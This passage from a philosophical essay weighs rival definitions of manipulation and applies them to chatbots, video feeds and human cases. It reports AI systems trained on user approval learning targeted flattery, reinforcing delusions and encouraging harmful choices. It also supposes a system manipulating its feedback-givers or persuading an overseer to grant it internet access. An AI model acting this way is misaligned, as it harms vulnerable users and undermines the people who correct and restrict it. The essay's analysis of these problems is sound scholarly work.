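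The wording about faulty mental states could also be more precise. Suppose the second user gives the correct date a thumbs-up because he believes the chatbot is the ghost of the canal's developer. His response benefits the chatbot and results from a faulty mental state, but the chatbot did not cause that state. Kenton and colleagues presumably meant that the system's message must cause the faulty state or make it worse.

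The case of the flattered user is realistic. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) describes experiments in which chatbots were trained on feedback from simulated users. In therapy-like conversations, the chatbot learned to encourage problematic behaviour in users who would reward it for this, but still gave other users appropriate advice. In another set-up, where users asked whether to do something harmful for the first time, such as try smoking, the chatbot learned to make the harmful choice more likely when that would lead to better feedback later in the conversation. It also learned to agree strongly with users' political opinions, even on harmful issues.

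These results show that training on approval can produce targeted flattery and bad advice, but not how often it does so with real people. Kenton and colleagues warn that simulated humans have quirks that real ones lack. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examined conversations with real users and found that 37.5% of the chatbots' messages ascribed grand significance to the user. One chatbot told a user that his idea was the kind that becomes "multibillion-dollar IP". The chatbots also sometimes dismissed counter-evidence that users encountered. Because the logs concern delusional spirals, the percentage is probably a poor guide to ordinary conversations. It also does not show that training on approval caused the flattery.

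### What would separate the two users?

The most obvious difference between the two users is that the chatbot helped one and harmed the other. Harm is one of four features that Carroll and colleagues think a definition of AI manipulation might use. The others are incentives, intent and covertness. They define covertness as the degree to which a person is unaware of how the system is trying to change them. They do not combine the four into a single definition, because they find problems with including each one and with leaving some out.

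Kenton and colleagues say that their definition includes behaviour that does the person no harm and may even benefit them. Carroll and colleagues, however, describe the definition's three causes as specific notions of harm. On that reading, the woman who learned the date of the canal's opening would have been harmed when she took the chatbot's word for it. The disagreement is partly about terminology, since bypassing someone's deliberation might be a process harm even when nothing bad comes of it.

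A chapter by El-Sayed, Brown and colleagues (2024) in *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, a report on AI systems that act on a user's behalf, comes closer to capturing what seems wrong in the second case. It defines manipulation as influence that bypasses people's rational capabilities, "at least in paradigmatic cases", in ways likely to subvert or degrade their decision-making. It singles out as particularly important the scenario in which an assistant subverts a user's deliberation without being open about it, and one could reasonably expect the outcome to favour the AI, its designers or a third party over the user.

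The chapter's example is a fitness assistant trained to maximise engagement. It withholds information about the risks of exercising too much and plays on users' worries about their bodies, and the users injure themselves. The man with the timetables fits this pattern well. He ends the conversation more deluded than he began, while the company gains a satisfied customer who will probably return. The woman and the company both benefit from the correct date, and nothing has degraded her decision-making.

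The chapter presents the lopsided outcome as a feature of one important scenario, not as a requirement for manipulation. It also limits its claim about bypassing to paradigmatic cases, which allows for manipulation that does not bypass anything. This makes the account more accurate but harder to apply, because someone who wants to know whether an unusual case is manipulation learns only that it isn't a paradigmatic one.

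A different approach is to ask what the users know. Hardly anyone fully understands how a language model produces an answer. If the chatbot counts as having a goal, the definition in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which requires a lack of full awareness or understanding, seems to cover both users. Read less strictly, "full" could mean that people should know roughly what is going on. The woman does, since she knows that she asked a question and received an answer, but the man doesn't know that the chatbot praises him because praise earns approval. Worries about the woman seem to fit better under reliability, where the same report mentions people's tendency to trust confident-sounding output uncritically. Her trust would have been a problem only if the chatbot had got the date wrong.

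Carroll and colleagues also think manipulation probably has to be covert. They argue from a version of the demarcation dilemma, which holds that any influence people know about must be either persuasion or coercion. This conflicts with the view of Kenton and colleagues, who include pressure as a form of manipulation even though people can usually see it. El-Sayed, Brown and colleagues treat covertness as common in manipulation but neither necessary nor sufficient for it. Their view is the most plausible of these, since guilt trips are often obvious.

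The last candidate is intent. For Carroll and colleagues, an AI system intends a behaviour if we can understand it as reasoning or planning about how the behaviour affects an objective. They acknowledge that there is no agreed way to measure intent, but argue that a definition without it risks being over-inclusive. During training, systems often try random actions to find out which ones earn a reward. Suppose one of these actions is covert and harmful, and the objective happens to reward it. Under a definition without intent, that action has to count as manipulation even if the system has done it only once, by accident.

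This is a problem for Kenton and colleagues because they introduced the benefit condition to exclude errors, and an error can be beneficial. A chatbot might misread a question and accidentally flatter someone, who then presses the thumbs-up. The response meets their condition because it helped the system, even though that benefit isn't why the system behaved as it did.

Akbulut and colleagues reintroduce something like intent when they define harmful manipulation as influencing someone's decision-making by "deliberately circumventing or depreciating" their capacity to reason. Taken seriously, the word "deliberately" excludes the accidental flattery, but it might also exclude the case of the man with the timetables, since it is far from clear that the chatbot did anything deliberately. The woman's case raises another difficulty. Akbulut and colleagues say that rational persuasion succeeds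 only if the evidence survives the person's scrutiny, and she did not scrutinise anything. So she was neither rationally persuaded nor, presumably, manipulated, and a definition that contrasts the two needs to allow for a large range of influence that is neither.

### A calculator, a map and a feed

Suppose someone types 17 × 24 into a calculator, sees 408 and believes it. On the loose reading of the bypassing criterion, the calculator has manipulated her. Kenton and colleagues' definition doesn't imply this, even if we extend it from text-producing AI to other machines, because a calculator has no objective that her response could serve. Its manufacturer may benefit from her trust, but the definition requires a benefit to the system. The agency-harm criterion doesn't count the calculator as manipulative either, at least in this one calculation, because she ends up with a true belief that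 she had good reason to accept.

A printed road map gives the same result. It influences which way people drive, often without much thought on their part, but the map gains nothing when they follow it. If the publisher prints a sponsor's restaurants in larger letters than the town hall, the publisher may well be using the map to manipulate tourists, but that doesn't make the map itself manipulative.

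A harder case is a navigation app that scores itself on how many drivers follow its suggested route. A driver sees the blue line and follows it without thinking, which improves the score. On the loose reading of "bypassed", Kenton and colleagues' definition counts this as manipulation, even though the route may be the best one available and she might follow a line on a printed map just as thoughtlessly. The two cases differ only in how the app works. Here, the charge that the definition is too broad is correct.

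Carroll and colleagues give a similar counterexample to an even broader proposal, which classifies all intentional influence by AI systems as manipulative. An AI tutor chooses the order of mathematics exercises to help students learn. Its designers reward it for changing what the students believe, and a tutor that didn't change their beliefs would be useless. Students can also consent to this influence, for instance by asking a recommender system to help them learn more mathematics. The reasons people worry about manipulation don't apply to this tutor, so a definition shouldn't count it as manipulative.

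Recommender feeds seem to be the strongest example of an entire technology that a definition would count as manipulative. Video services commonly rank videos by measures such as clicks and watch time, so almost anything that keeps a person watching improves the system's results. Carroll and colleagues suggest that such a system might lead people into a long series of videos and exploit the sunk-cost fallacy, the tendency to continue something because one has already put time into it. A viewer who reaches the seventh video for this reason is in a faulty mental state, and the definition counts her as manipulated.

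But she might also read the description of a documentary, consider whether she has time for it, and decide to watch. This also raises the system's score, but nothing has bypassed her deliberation, distorted her beliefs or put her under pressure. Kenton and colleagues' definition therefore applies to particular responses to a feed rather than to the whole feed. The claim that effect-based definitions catch every influential technology is overstated, even for technologies designed to influence people.

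It is much harder to say how often real feeds manipulate people. Carroll and colleagues note that social media companies have had to demote angry posts and clickbait in their rankings. This suggests that the systems may have learned to promote such material, although the same pattern could arise from what people post and what others like to read. Outside researchers rarely have access to the systems, and companies have little reason to publish evidence of manipulation. The period over which a system optimises also matters, because a system that maximises engagement over months could gradually shift a person's habits, even though no single recommendation could make them addicted. Such a gradual shift would be difficult to detect.

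The definition is too broad in covering navigation apps, but it also misses some manipulation by chatbots. Carroll and colleagues point out that manipulative behaviour can come from a system's training data rather than from its objective. A language model trained only to predict text may reproduce a guilt trip learned from novels. The user may give in, but her response does not affect how well the model predicts text, so on the narrowest reading it does not benefit the system.

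Jessica Pepp, Rachel Sterken and colleagues discuss another condition, which deals with accidents more neatly, in a chapter of *The Philosophy of Online Manipulation*, edited by Jongepier and Klenk (2022). They imagine Jane, who is superstitious about stepping on cracks in the pavement. She mistakes a thin streak of mud for a crack, becomes anxious and steps around it. The mud has given her a false belief and an unwarranted fear, so an account based only on how she was influenced would seem to imply that the mud manipulated her. Pepp and colleagues propose that a thing's behaviour or features can manipulate people only if they occur *partly because* they tend to have that sort of influence. The mud fails this condition because its resemblance to a crack has nothing to do with its tendency to frighten people. An advertising system meets the condition, since it shows someone a particular advertisement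 because that advertisement is likely to get her to click.

This condition is necessary but not sufficient. The navigation app and the publisher of a good map both draw blue lines because people tend to follow them, yet neither is manipulative. Pepp and colleagues therefore define manipulation by combining the condition with an account such as Barnhill's, on which manipulation makes people's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the ideals for them in ways that are typically not in their interest. This definition correctly implies that the chatbot manipulates the man but not the woman. His belief falls short of a reasonable ideal and hers does not, and the chatbot flatters him because flattery tends to please people like him.

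The combined account also excludes accidental flattery, unless training later reinforces it. But it is no longer a pure outcome criterion, because whether flattery counts as manipulative now also depends on how it came about.

### Is it better to notice too much?

Kenton and colleagues admit that their definition may be "too wide-ranging". Besides the smoking images, they mention stories that play on the emotions, plot twists, and jokes that work by briefly making people believe something false. They suggest that some of these might not count if the system makes clear that it is providing entertainment. This does little to narrow the definition, because a sad story can still bypass deliberation when the reader knows it is a story, and the definition makes no exception for entertainment that is labelled as such.

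Their main defence is that people responsible for safety would rather know about all such behaviour, including the harmless kind, so that designers can decide whether to do anything about it. They do not claim that manipulation is always wrong. Similarly, they count white lies as deception even when the lies benefit the listener.

This is a reasonable attitude if missing a case could be very harmful, and two of their examples suggest that it could. In one, a system manipulates the people who give it feedback. Designers rely on that feedback to correct the system, so if the manipulation succeeds, they are less likely to correct it. In the other, a system persuades the person in charge of restricting it to give it more freedom, such as internet access. A company worried about such cases could reasonably accept many false alarms about sad stories.

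Klenk replies that such a broad concept covers too many phenomena and obscures what manipulation is, and that designs aimed at avoiding all of them "may be overburdened with requirements". An engineer told to remove every influence that bypasses deliberation, creates an inaccurate impression or has a downside would have to examine jokes, reminders, default settings and cheerful greetings, and the mathematics tutor might not be able to teach at all.

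Combining three causes with "or" creates further problems for the engineer. Klenk observes that a measure against one cause may do nothing about another. A notice disclosing that a chatbot's designers trained it to please people might help the man with the timetables, because he didn't know this. It would not help someone whose chatbot threatens to stop talking to her, because she already knows what is happening. A company could therefore announce that it had designed its product to avoid "manipulation" after addressing only one of the three causes. Klenk also thinks regulators would find it harder to respond uniformly, since different reasons for calling something manipulative require different remedies.

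He considers the possible defence that no one of the three causes is sufficient and that they only indicate a family resemblance. This would make the definition less overbroad, but Kenton and colleagues would have to change it, because it requires only one of the causes.

The seriousness of the practical problem depends on the numbers. Suppose a company runs a monitor on 100,000 conversations, of which 1,000 are manipulative. It can use a broad test or a narrow one, with these invented results.

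| | Broad test | Narrow test |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulative conversations caught | 950 | 700 |
| Manipulative conversations missed | 50 | 300 |
| Innocent conversations flagged | 9,900 | 990 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 8.8% | 41% |

The broad test wrongly flags one innocent conversation in ten, but innocent conversations so outnumber manipulative ones that more than nine in ten flags are false alarms. Compared with the narrow test, it catches 250 more manipulative conversations and produces 8,910 more false alarms, or about 36 for each extra one it catches. The broad test is the better choice if missing a manipulative conversation is more than about 36 times as bad as flagging an innocent one.

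This depends on what the company does with the flags. If an employee spends five minutes reading each flagged conversation, the broad test takes about 900 hours of work and the narrow test about 140. A large company could probably afford the extra hours. If the software automatically blocks every flagged reply, it wrongly disrupts 9,900 conversations, and users will soon notice that the chatbot doesn't tell jokes. Kenton and colleagues are thinking mainly of human review and Klenk of automatic blocking, which explains much of their disagreement.

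The broad test's usefulness also depends on how common manipulation is. Suppose the company already suspects a particular model, and 10,000 of its 100,000 conversations are manipulative. With the same error rates, about 51% of the broad test's flags would be correct. So a test might be quite useful for investigating a suspect system even if it is useless for everyday monitoring.

Better software may not be enough to remove the false alarms. Klenk notes that "you promised to give it to me!" could belong to a manipulative guilt trip or to an innocent conversation. He doubts that any pattern of words reliably indicates manipulation, and thinks a classifier would have to consider the context and the motive or origin of the message. Kenton and colleagues suggest having a separate person evaluate a conversation, so that the system cannot manipulate its own evaluator, but Klenk points out that people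 have a questionable record of spotting manipulation.

The monitor example can't settle which definition is correct, because its error counts depend on already knowing which 1,000 conversations are manipulative. If Kenton and colleagues' definition is right, many of the 9,900 supposed false alarms may be manipulation after all, though of a harmless kind. We can call them mistakes only if we already have a narrower idea of manipulation. Klenk distinguishes a narrow standard for choosing a concept, which requires it to capture all and only the cases of manipulation, from a broad one, on which its practical and moral consequences matter too. The safety defence relies on the broad standard. It gives a good reason to look for everything on Kenton and colleagues' list, but not to believe that all of it is manipulation.

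### Manipulation-like influence

Some philosophers would object to both the broad test and the narrow one because they doubt that a machine can manipulate anybody. In another chapter of *The Philosophy of Online Manipulation*, Sven Nyholm relies on Baron's view that manipulativeness is a vice. Only moral agents can have vices and be responsible for them, and he does not think any current technology is a moral agent. He also finds it too simple to call technology merely a tool, since some machines can pursue goals for a while without direct human control.

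Nyholm therefore proposes that technologies can influence people in a *manipulation-like* way. He compares this with the emotion-like behaviour of a robot that may have the facial expressions of a happy person without feeling anything. Similarly, a robot that seems to love its owner may deceive him, pressure him and play on his needs, as a human manipulator would, without the agency that makes manipulation a vice. Nyholm adds that people and machines can manipulate *together*. Even if a video service's software does most of the manipulating, employees choose what it should maximise, monitor the results and decide whether to keep using it, so we can hold them responsible for the "watch next" prompt.

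Pepp and colleagues consider a related idea, which they call loose talk. We say that a thermometer tells us the temperature, and nobody takes this to mean that it can speak. Calling an algorithm manipulative might be similarly useful if it helps us predict what the algorithm will do, or criticise its developers and decide how to regulate it.

However, Pepp and colleagues think it more promising to adopt a concept of manipulation that does not require intentions, whether or not this is what people now mean by the word. This is partly because it would group together influences that threaten people in similar ways, and partly because regulators would not have to make unreliable judgements about states of mind. They would still exclude the mud on the pavement, partly because its effect on Jane is a one-off. Preventing such accidents would achieve very little, whereas a feed that works by distorting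 people's judgement will do so repeatedly.

The choice between "manipulation" and "manipulation-like" affects blame, and it could matter in court if a law prohibited manipulation without defining it. But it does little to answer the charge of overbreadth. A navigation app that shows a driver the best route doesn't influence her in a manipulation-like way either, and to explain why not, Nyholm would need to say which similarities to human manipulation count. His examples involve deception, pressure and playing on people's weaknesses, which are close to two of the three causes in Kenton and colleagues' definition. He leaves out the third, bypassed deliberation, which accounts for most of the cases the definition wrongly counts as manipulation.

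## Narrowing the definition by what the influencer aims at

Bianca kills an innocent man because Al told her the man was about to detonate a bomb. A definition based only on the effect on Bianca can't distinguish the case where Al lied from the one where he made an honest mistake, so the obvious remedy is to add a condition on the source of the influence. This should also avoid counting helpful people as manipulators, such as a doctor whose patient takes her word, because they aren't trying to lead anyone astray. But it is difficult to exclude them without also excluding software that manipulates, or people who manipulate others without quite meaning to.

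### Leading someone astray

Noggle (1996), in *Manipulative Actions*, thinks that all manipulators try to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the ideals that govern them. A belief falls short if it is false, an emotion if it does not suit the situation, and attention if it dwells on something that matters little to the choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this a *trickery* account because it extends the idea of deception from false beliefs to other faulty mental states.

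On this account, Iago is a manipulator because he is trying to give Othello a false belief and unwarranted jealousy, even though Othello deliberates at length. Jones, the sceptical candidate who quotes Scripture, is also a manipulator, provided he wants religious voters to think he shares their faith.

More importantly, it removes many of the bypassing criterion's false positives. The officials who put pictures of diseased lungs on cigarette packets presumably think that smokers should fear lung cancer more than they do, so they are not manipulating anyone by trying to increase that fear, even if the pictures work through disgust. Similarly, the trusted doctor believes that the drug will help and that her patient is right to trust her, so she is not trying to put the patient in a faulty mental state, however little evidence the patient has weighed. She would rightly count as manipulative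 if she thought the drug was useless and recommended it for a commission.

### Faulty by whose standard?

Noggle's test is whether the mental state is less than ideal "as the manipulator sees it" (*Manipulative Actions*, abstract). The philosopher Claudia Mills similarly says that manipulators disguise reasons they know to be bad as good ones. Hanna and Sunstein think the state or reason must actually be faulty, whatever the influencer believes.

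Two further cases help compare these standards. In *Manipulation, injustice, and technology*, Klenk (2022) imagines that Desdemona really has been unfaithful. Othello's belief is then true, but he could still complain about how Iago led him to it. The other case is Barnhill's story of a father, Mike, who makes his daughter, Janice, cancel a holiday. In the version quoted in Klenk (2021), Mike sincerely thinks that Janice ought to feel extremely guilty for worrying her parents. The table is based on the assumption that he is wrong.

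| Case | Faulty in the influencer's eyes? | Faulty in fact? | Intuitively manipulation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Al lies to Bianca about the bomb | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Al is honestly mistaken about the bomb | No | Yes | No |
| Iago lies about Desdemona, who happens to be unfaithful | Yes | No | Yes |
| Mike makes Janice feel guilt that he thinks she deserves | No | Yes | Yes |

The influencer's standard gives the intuitive verdict in the first three cases, while the objective standard does so in only two. Combining them does not help, because Al's honest mistake counts as manipulation if either kind of fault is enough, and Iago and Mike do not count as manipulators if both are required. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Barnhill suggests that we use the word "manipulation" inconsistently on this point, and the table tends to support her.

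Noggle's choice seems better overall, but it is lenient toward people with odd ideas about what others should think and feel. By this standard, a cult leader who sincerely believes that his followers should be terrified of leaving does not manipulate them by terrifying them. Anna also does not manipulate Bob when she hides facts about fetal development from him because she thinks they would mislead him. Anyone who agrees with Breakey that she does manipulate him has to accept that the standard misses a real case of manipulation.

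### Pressure and weakness of will

Klenk's *Interpersonal Manipulation* describes a husband, Mark, a terrible cook who tells his wife Carola, "Eat the food I cooked for you or I will hurt myself." This seems clearly manipulative, but it is hard to find a faulty mental state that Mark is trying to produce. Carola knows that the food is bad, and she may be right to take the threat seriously. The trickery account has the same trouble with nagging and peer pressure.

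In *Manipulation: Its Nature, Mechanisms, and Moral Status* (2025), Noggle therefore broadens his theory into the Mistake Account, which defines manipulation as influence that operates by inducing a mistake. A faulty mental state is one kind of mistake, and *akrasia*, or weakness of will, is another. People are akratic when they act against their own judgement about what would be best. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Noggle holds that manipulative pressure works when and because the target chooses akratically.

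This fits the man who openly tempts his rival, a recovering alcoholic, until she drinks, without changing her mind about whether she should. It may also fit parents who buy a phone they still think is a bad idea. The philosopher Michael Cholbi offers a possible mechanism, ego depletion, in which resisting temptation wears people down until they form intentions that do not reflect their considered values.

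Other kinds of pressure seem to work even on people who are not weak-willed. Carola might reasonably conclude that keeping Mark safe is worth a bad lunch. Noggle could reply that giving in is still a mistake, since it will encourage Mark to make more threats. Perhaps it will, but it would be strange if Mark stopped being manipulative whenever giving in really was Carola's best option. The Mistake Account covers some of the cases that the trickery account misses, but probably not all of them. Because it still requires a mistake, it does not count the smoking warning or the trusted doctor as manipulative.

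Klenk has another counterexample that involves neither pressure nor any obvious mistake. A politician who does not care about the environment finds that voters do. She gives them good arguments for protecting it and wins the election. If the voters believe that she cares, Noggle can say that she has tricked them. But if she never pretended to care and keeps her promises once elected, it is not clear that she has manipulated anyone.

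The most serious omission concerns technology. Klenk describes website owners who use automated tests that compare several designs and install whichever sells the most. The winning design may contain "dark patterns", such as a cancellation process so tiresome that customers give up. The owners wanted an effective page and never intended to trick anyone, and the software presumably has no intentions. An account that requires an intention to trick people or induce a mistake will therefore not count this as manipulation, nor will it count the "watch next" prompt, which no human selected.

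### Indifference to reasons

Klenk thinks Noggle is wrong to look for a wish to spoil people's beliefs or emotions, because most manipulators have no particular wish to do that. A cafeteria manager who puts the salad in front wants people to eat it. If they choose it for no good reason, that is a side effect. In Klenk's view, manipulators have in common that they don't care whether people choose for good reasons.

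Klenk defines manipulative action by two conditions:

1. The influencer aims to get the target to do, think or feel something by a particular method.
2. The influencer disregards whether this method reveals to the target any reasons there may be to do, think or feel it.

He called this carelessness at first, but later preferred *indifference*, because manipulators often plan their influence very carefully.

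The second condition concerns the method, not the outcome. Parents may know excellent reasons for a child to go to bed and still manipulate him by using a trick that reveals none of them. In an example from Klenk, a marketer who puts up a poster setting out the actual benefits of a new medicine can avoid manipulating passers-by without caring about the aims of each of them. A method reveals reasons if it makes people more likely to recognise and respond to them, and Klenk allows that feelings, like arguments, can do this.

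This covers pressure without appealing to weakness of will. Mark wants Carola to eat, and he does not care whether his threat helps her see any reason to like the food. It also covers Mike's case, since he may be sincere about his daughter's guilt but chooses his words for their effect on her.

To apply the criterion, we can ask what the influencer would have done if the method had *not* revealed any reasons. Klenk uses the example of Headspace, a meditation app that sends its users reminders. If the designers would have sent them anyway, perhaps to keep people using the app, the reminders are manipulative. They are not manipulative if the designers chose them to show users why they might want to meditate. (Klenk actually writes that "no" is the incriminating answer to this question, but his definition requires "yes".)

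*Interpersonal Manipulation* contains a stricter version, in which influence is also manipulative if the method merely fails to reveal reasons. That seems to make the definition too broad again, because a teacher who sincerely tries to explain fractions but only confuses the class would be manipulating them.

For systems without intentions, Klenk replaces the aim with a *function*. The "watch next" prompt's function is to get people to watch another video. If revealing reasons to watch is not its function, the prompt is manipulative. To look for indifference, he suggests comparing what a system does with what it would have done if its aim had been to reveal reasons. An engineer could compare the existing prompt with one designed to tell viewers what the next video contains and how long it lasts. If the service uses a five-second countdown instead, that is some evidence of indifference.

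Klenk's criterion classifies the prompt itself, while Kenton and colleagues' definition applies to particular responses. By Klenk's criterion, then, the prompt is manipulative even when it leads a viewer to a sensible choice. This is plausible for an attempt to trick someone who would have agreed anyway, but less plausible if the prompt only showed the viewer the title.

### Harmless things chosen for their effect

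People choose many harmless forms of influence for their effect, so the indifference criterion seems to bring back much of the overbreadth that Noggle's account removed. A job candidate wears a suit because it makes a good impression, not to reveal a reason to hire him. A passenger who shouts to make the driver brake would presumably have shouted even if the noise only startled the driver into braking. Both appear to satisfy Klenk's two conditions.

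On Klenk's view, even the smoking warning may count as manipulation. Suppose a health ministry tests twenty pictures and prints the one that makes the most smokers quit. Noggle would not call this manipulation if the ministry thinks the fear the picture causes is appropriate. For Klenk, it depends on whether the ministry would have printed the same picture had it revealed no reason to quit. A ministry that looked only at how many smokers quit might well have done so. The trusted doctor is less likely to count as manipulating her patient, at least if she recommends the drug in order to give him a reason to take it.

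The problem extends to rational persuasion. A barrister may give a jury only sound arguments because they win cases, and would use bad ones if those worked better. On Klenk's criterion, the barrister is manipulating the jury, just as the politician manipulates voters who care about the environment. The same speech can then be both manipulation and rational persuasion, so the two are no longer different kinds of influence. Klenk also accepts that coercion may turn out to be a form of manipulation, distinguished by further features such as force.

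Klenk anticipates the objection that very many sales will count as manipulative. He replies that manipulation need not be wrong, and that we should not give the word a negative meaning from the start. This reply has the same drawback as Cohen's neutral concept. It also fits awkwardly with Klenk's later work on design, which treats manipulation as something for engineers to avoid. There he complains that Kenton and colleagues' broad definition would overburden engineers with requirements, but a requirement to remove everything chosen for its effect would hardly be easier to meet.

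A chatbot that learns from its users' approval will learn both to give the correct date of the Suez Canal's opening and to flatter a deluded user, because people tend to reward both replies. If the only function of these replies is to earn approval, both are manipulative, and the criterion fails to distinguish informing one user from flattering the other. Klenk himself worries that generative AI may count as necessarily manipulative, which would blur the boundary between its legitimate and illegitimate uses.

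We could narrow the criterion by calling influence manipulative only if the aim of revealing reasons played no part in the choice of method. A ministry that considered only pictures of real smoking-related diseases, and then chose the most effective, might pass this test. A chatbot whose training rewards accuracy as well as approval might pass too. But a video service could then pass by giving "usefulness to the viewer" 1% of the weight in its rankings. If we reply that 1% is too little, we have to say how much is enough, which is the same difficulty that Sunstein's word "sufficiently" raises about deliberation.

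### Manipulating without meaning to

Like Klenk, Baron thinks that manipulators need not intend to lead people astray. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Baron argues that it is enough if they aim to get the other person to do what they want and are reckless about how they do it. Mike could be reckless in Baron's sense if he is so determined to keep Janice at home that he never asks whether her guilt is reasonable.

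Kate Manne's example goes further. Joan gives extravagant gifts to relatives who she thinks give her too little attention. As Manne describes them, the gifts seem to be a manipulative attempt to make the relatives feel guilty, although Joan does not consciously intend this. Manne adds that people can behave manipulatively even while consciously intending not to.

Joan is a problem for the trickery account, at least if it requires a conscious intention. She has no conscious plan to make anyone feel guilty, and if someone pointed out the guilt, she might well say that her relatives deserved it. The indifference criterion covers her more easily, because disregard need not be conscious. But it may also cover a grandmother who sends generous presents in the hope of a visit and whose grandchildren are simply pleased. The most noticeable difference between the two women is in the effect on the targets,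 since Joan's gifts make them feel guilty.

Those who think manipulation requires a conscious intention can deny that Joan is manipulative and say that her gifts merely have an unfortunate effect. Their view is harder to defend for people who manipulate habitually. Len Bowers, a professor of psychiatric nursing, describes the manipulative behaviour of some patients with personality disorders as frequent and as "an integral part of their interpersonal style". It would be surprising if each instance required a separate conscious plan.

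The cases do seem to show that manipulation does not require a *conscious* intention to mislead, but it may still require some aim. Baron's manipulator wants something from the target, and Joan presumably wants attention, even if she would not describe it that way.

Baron's idea also suggests a narrower account of manipulative software than Klenk's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions the possibility that an algorithm is manipulative when its *designer* did not take enough care to prevent manipulative interactions with users. A navigation app would then not count as manipulative if the company checks whether its suggested routes are good, even if the app also tries to get drivers to follow them. A video app would count as manipulative if the company installs whatever keeps people watching and never looks at how it does so.

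This removes false positives that the indifference criterion keeps, but it misses any manipulation that a careful designer could not have foreseen. It also risks circularity, because the designer has to take care that the system does not manipulate people. We therefore need an independent description of what she should look for. Faulty mental states and weak-willed choices are reasonable candidates, though these are largely effects on the user.

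Baron's broader theory does less to define manipulation. She treats manipulativeness as a vice of excess in how much, and by what means, we try to influence others. The opposite vice is that of someone who won't even try to stop a drunk friend from driving home. But coercion is also excessive influence, as is pestering someone with sound arguments after he has asked you to stop, and excess alone doesn't make either one manipulation.

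### Doing without a definition

If every condition on the influencer either counts some harmless influence as manipulation or excludes some real manipulation, perhaps we should stop looking for the right condition. Cohen has already done so with his cluster theory. Sophie Gibert and Barnhill suggest, more practically, that we can answer many of the important questions without finding such a condition.

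Gibert argues that manipulation is never wrong *because* it is manipulation. When it is wrong, its wrongness is "nothing over and above the wrong of infringing other rights" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). On this view, it hardly matters morally whether a candidate's suit counts as manipulative, since wearing it infringes nobody's rights. An overly broad definition would still misclassify such cases, but calling them manipulation would no longer imply that anyone had done wrong.

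According to the encyclopedia, Gibert has to show both that every clearly wrongful case of manipulation infringes a right and that we have independent grounds for believing in that right. Iago is an easy case if people have a right not to be lied to. The man who tempts his alcoholic colleague is a much harder case, because he tells her no lies and she is free to refuse the drinks. We could say that she has a right not to have her weaknesses exploited to make her act against her own judgement, but this sounds rather like a right not to be manipulated under another name.

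Renzo criticised Gibert's view in a 2025 paper. His own theory, on which manipulators co-opt their targets' agency, suggests a likely reason for the disagreement. If that theory is right, manipulation is wrong in a way that other infringements of rights are not. Gibert could answer that people have a right not to be used in this way. The dispute would then depend on whether anyone can state that right without describing manipulation.

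Klenk also connects manipulation with injustice, but he uses injustice to define what it is to be manipulated. On his definition, a person's behaviour is manipulated if an injustice explains it in the right way. Technology could then manipulate people whether or not it has any agency. The phrase "in the right way" is needed to exclude cases like one from the philosopher David Enoch. A kidnapped woman finds a piano in the cellar where she is held and comes to love playing it. An injustice led to her passion, but nobody would call it manipulated. According to Klenk, this is because she would have developed it in similar circumstances without the injustice.

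This explanation may exclude too much. Othello might have come to suspect Desdemona in similar circumstances without any injustice, for instance if she had accidentally dropped the handkerchief in the wrong place. The account therefore needs a way to decide which circumstances are similar enough. It also makes the breadth of the indifference criterion more troubling. Klenk counts indifferent influence as an injustice, though often a trivial one, so if the candidate's suit is manipulative, he has slightly wronged the interviewer.

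Barnhill's advice to look for the specific troubling feature avoids these difficulties. In the chatbot's case, the troubling features are the praise that strengthened a user's delusion and the training that rewarded that praise. The correct date has no comparable feature, so nobody needs to explain why it isn't manipulation. The countdown on a video service might be troubling because it leaves viewers very little time to decide, and a company could fix that by removing the countdown.

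The approach does not classify anything, so strictly speaking it removes no false positives and loses no real cases. But it does not help a court that has to apply a law against "manipulation", or two researchers who want to know whether they are counting the same thing. It also leaves the hardest judgement until afterwards. Flattery, urgency and appeals to guilt are only sometimes a problem, and it is difficult to say when without asking what they do to the person they are used on.

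## Narrowing the definition by requiring harm to interests

A definition could keep the test of impaired decision-making and add that the influence must harm the target's interests. Guilt trips and countdowns would then be manipulative only if they leave people worse off. The interview suit would no longer be manipulative, because it probably doesn't harm the interviewer, even if it makes her think slightly too well of the candidate. Barnhill's definition and the European Union's ban on manipulative AI both include a condition of this kind.

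### Faults that are typically bad for us

Barnhill arrived at her condition by trying to repair Noggle's account, on which manipulators try to make people's mental states fall short of the relevant ideals. In one of her fictional cases, an adviser wants a president to invade another country and tells him that looking tough will get him re-elected. The president wants to be re-elected, so he invades. Nobody should start a war for that reason, and the adviser knows it, so Noggle's account seems to count the adviser as a manipulator. Barnhill thinks he only gave information and advice. She compares the president with Janice, whose father made her feel so guilty that she cancelled her holiday. The president feels too little guilt and Janice feels too much, but only the president's failing is likely to serve his own interests.

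Barnhill rejects the simplest way to use this difference, which is to say that manipulation makes people act against their best interests. A nurse who flirts with a stubborn patient until he takes his heart medicine manipulates him, even though taking it is good for him. Barnhill's 2014 definition, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, therefore requires only that people fall short of the ideals in ways "typically not in [their] self-interest", or in ways likely to be against it in the present context. The nurse presumably meets the first alternative, because people who make medical decisions to please someone attractive will usually do worse than people who think about their health, even though this patient did well.

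The second alternative covers an adviser who secretly works for the president's opponent. He stirs up the president's malice towards graduates of a rival university, knowing that voters will notice and dislike it in a debate. Barnhill thinks that cold, well-controlled malice usually helps a politician, but here it hurts the president.

The word "typically" makes the condition depend on how we describe the fault. Deciding on the basis of a flirtation is typically bad for patients, but doing what a nurse asks is typically good for them, and the patient did both. The first description seems to be the relevant one because it explains what was wrong with his decision. But then we have to identify the fault in his reasoning before we can ask whether such faults are harmful.

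The condition also overlooks harm to people other than the person manipulated. Suppose a man means to share an inheritance with his sister, and a cousin who hates her works on his greed until he keeps it all. He is richer, and greed of this sort may typically make people richer. Most of us would still say the cousin manipulated him. Barnhill could answer that losing his sister is also against his interests, but that may not be true if he didn't like her much.

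### Manipulation that does its target good

Suppose a smoker's scan shows nothing wrong, but his doctor frowns at it, says nothing for a while, and then remarks that a man who wanted to see his daughter married would stop smoking today. The patient concludes that the doctor has found something. He is terrified, stops smoking, and lives ten years longer than he otherwise would have.

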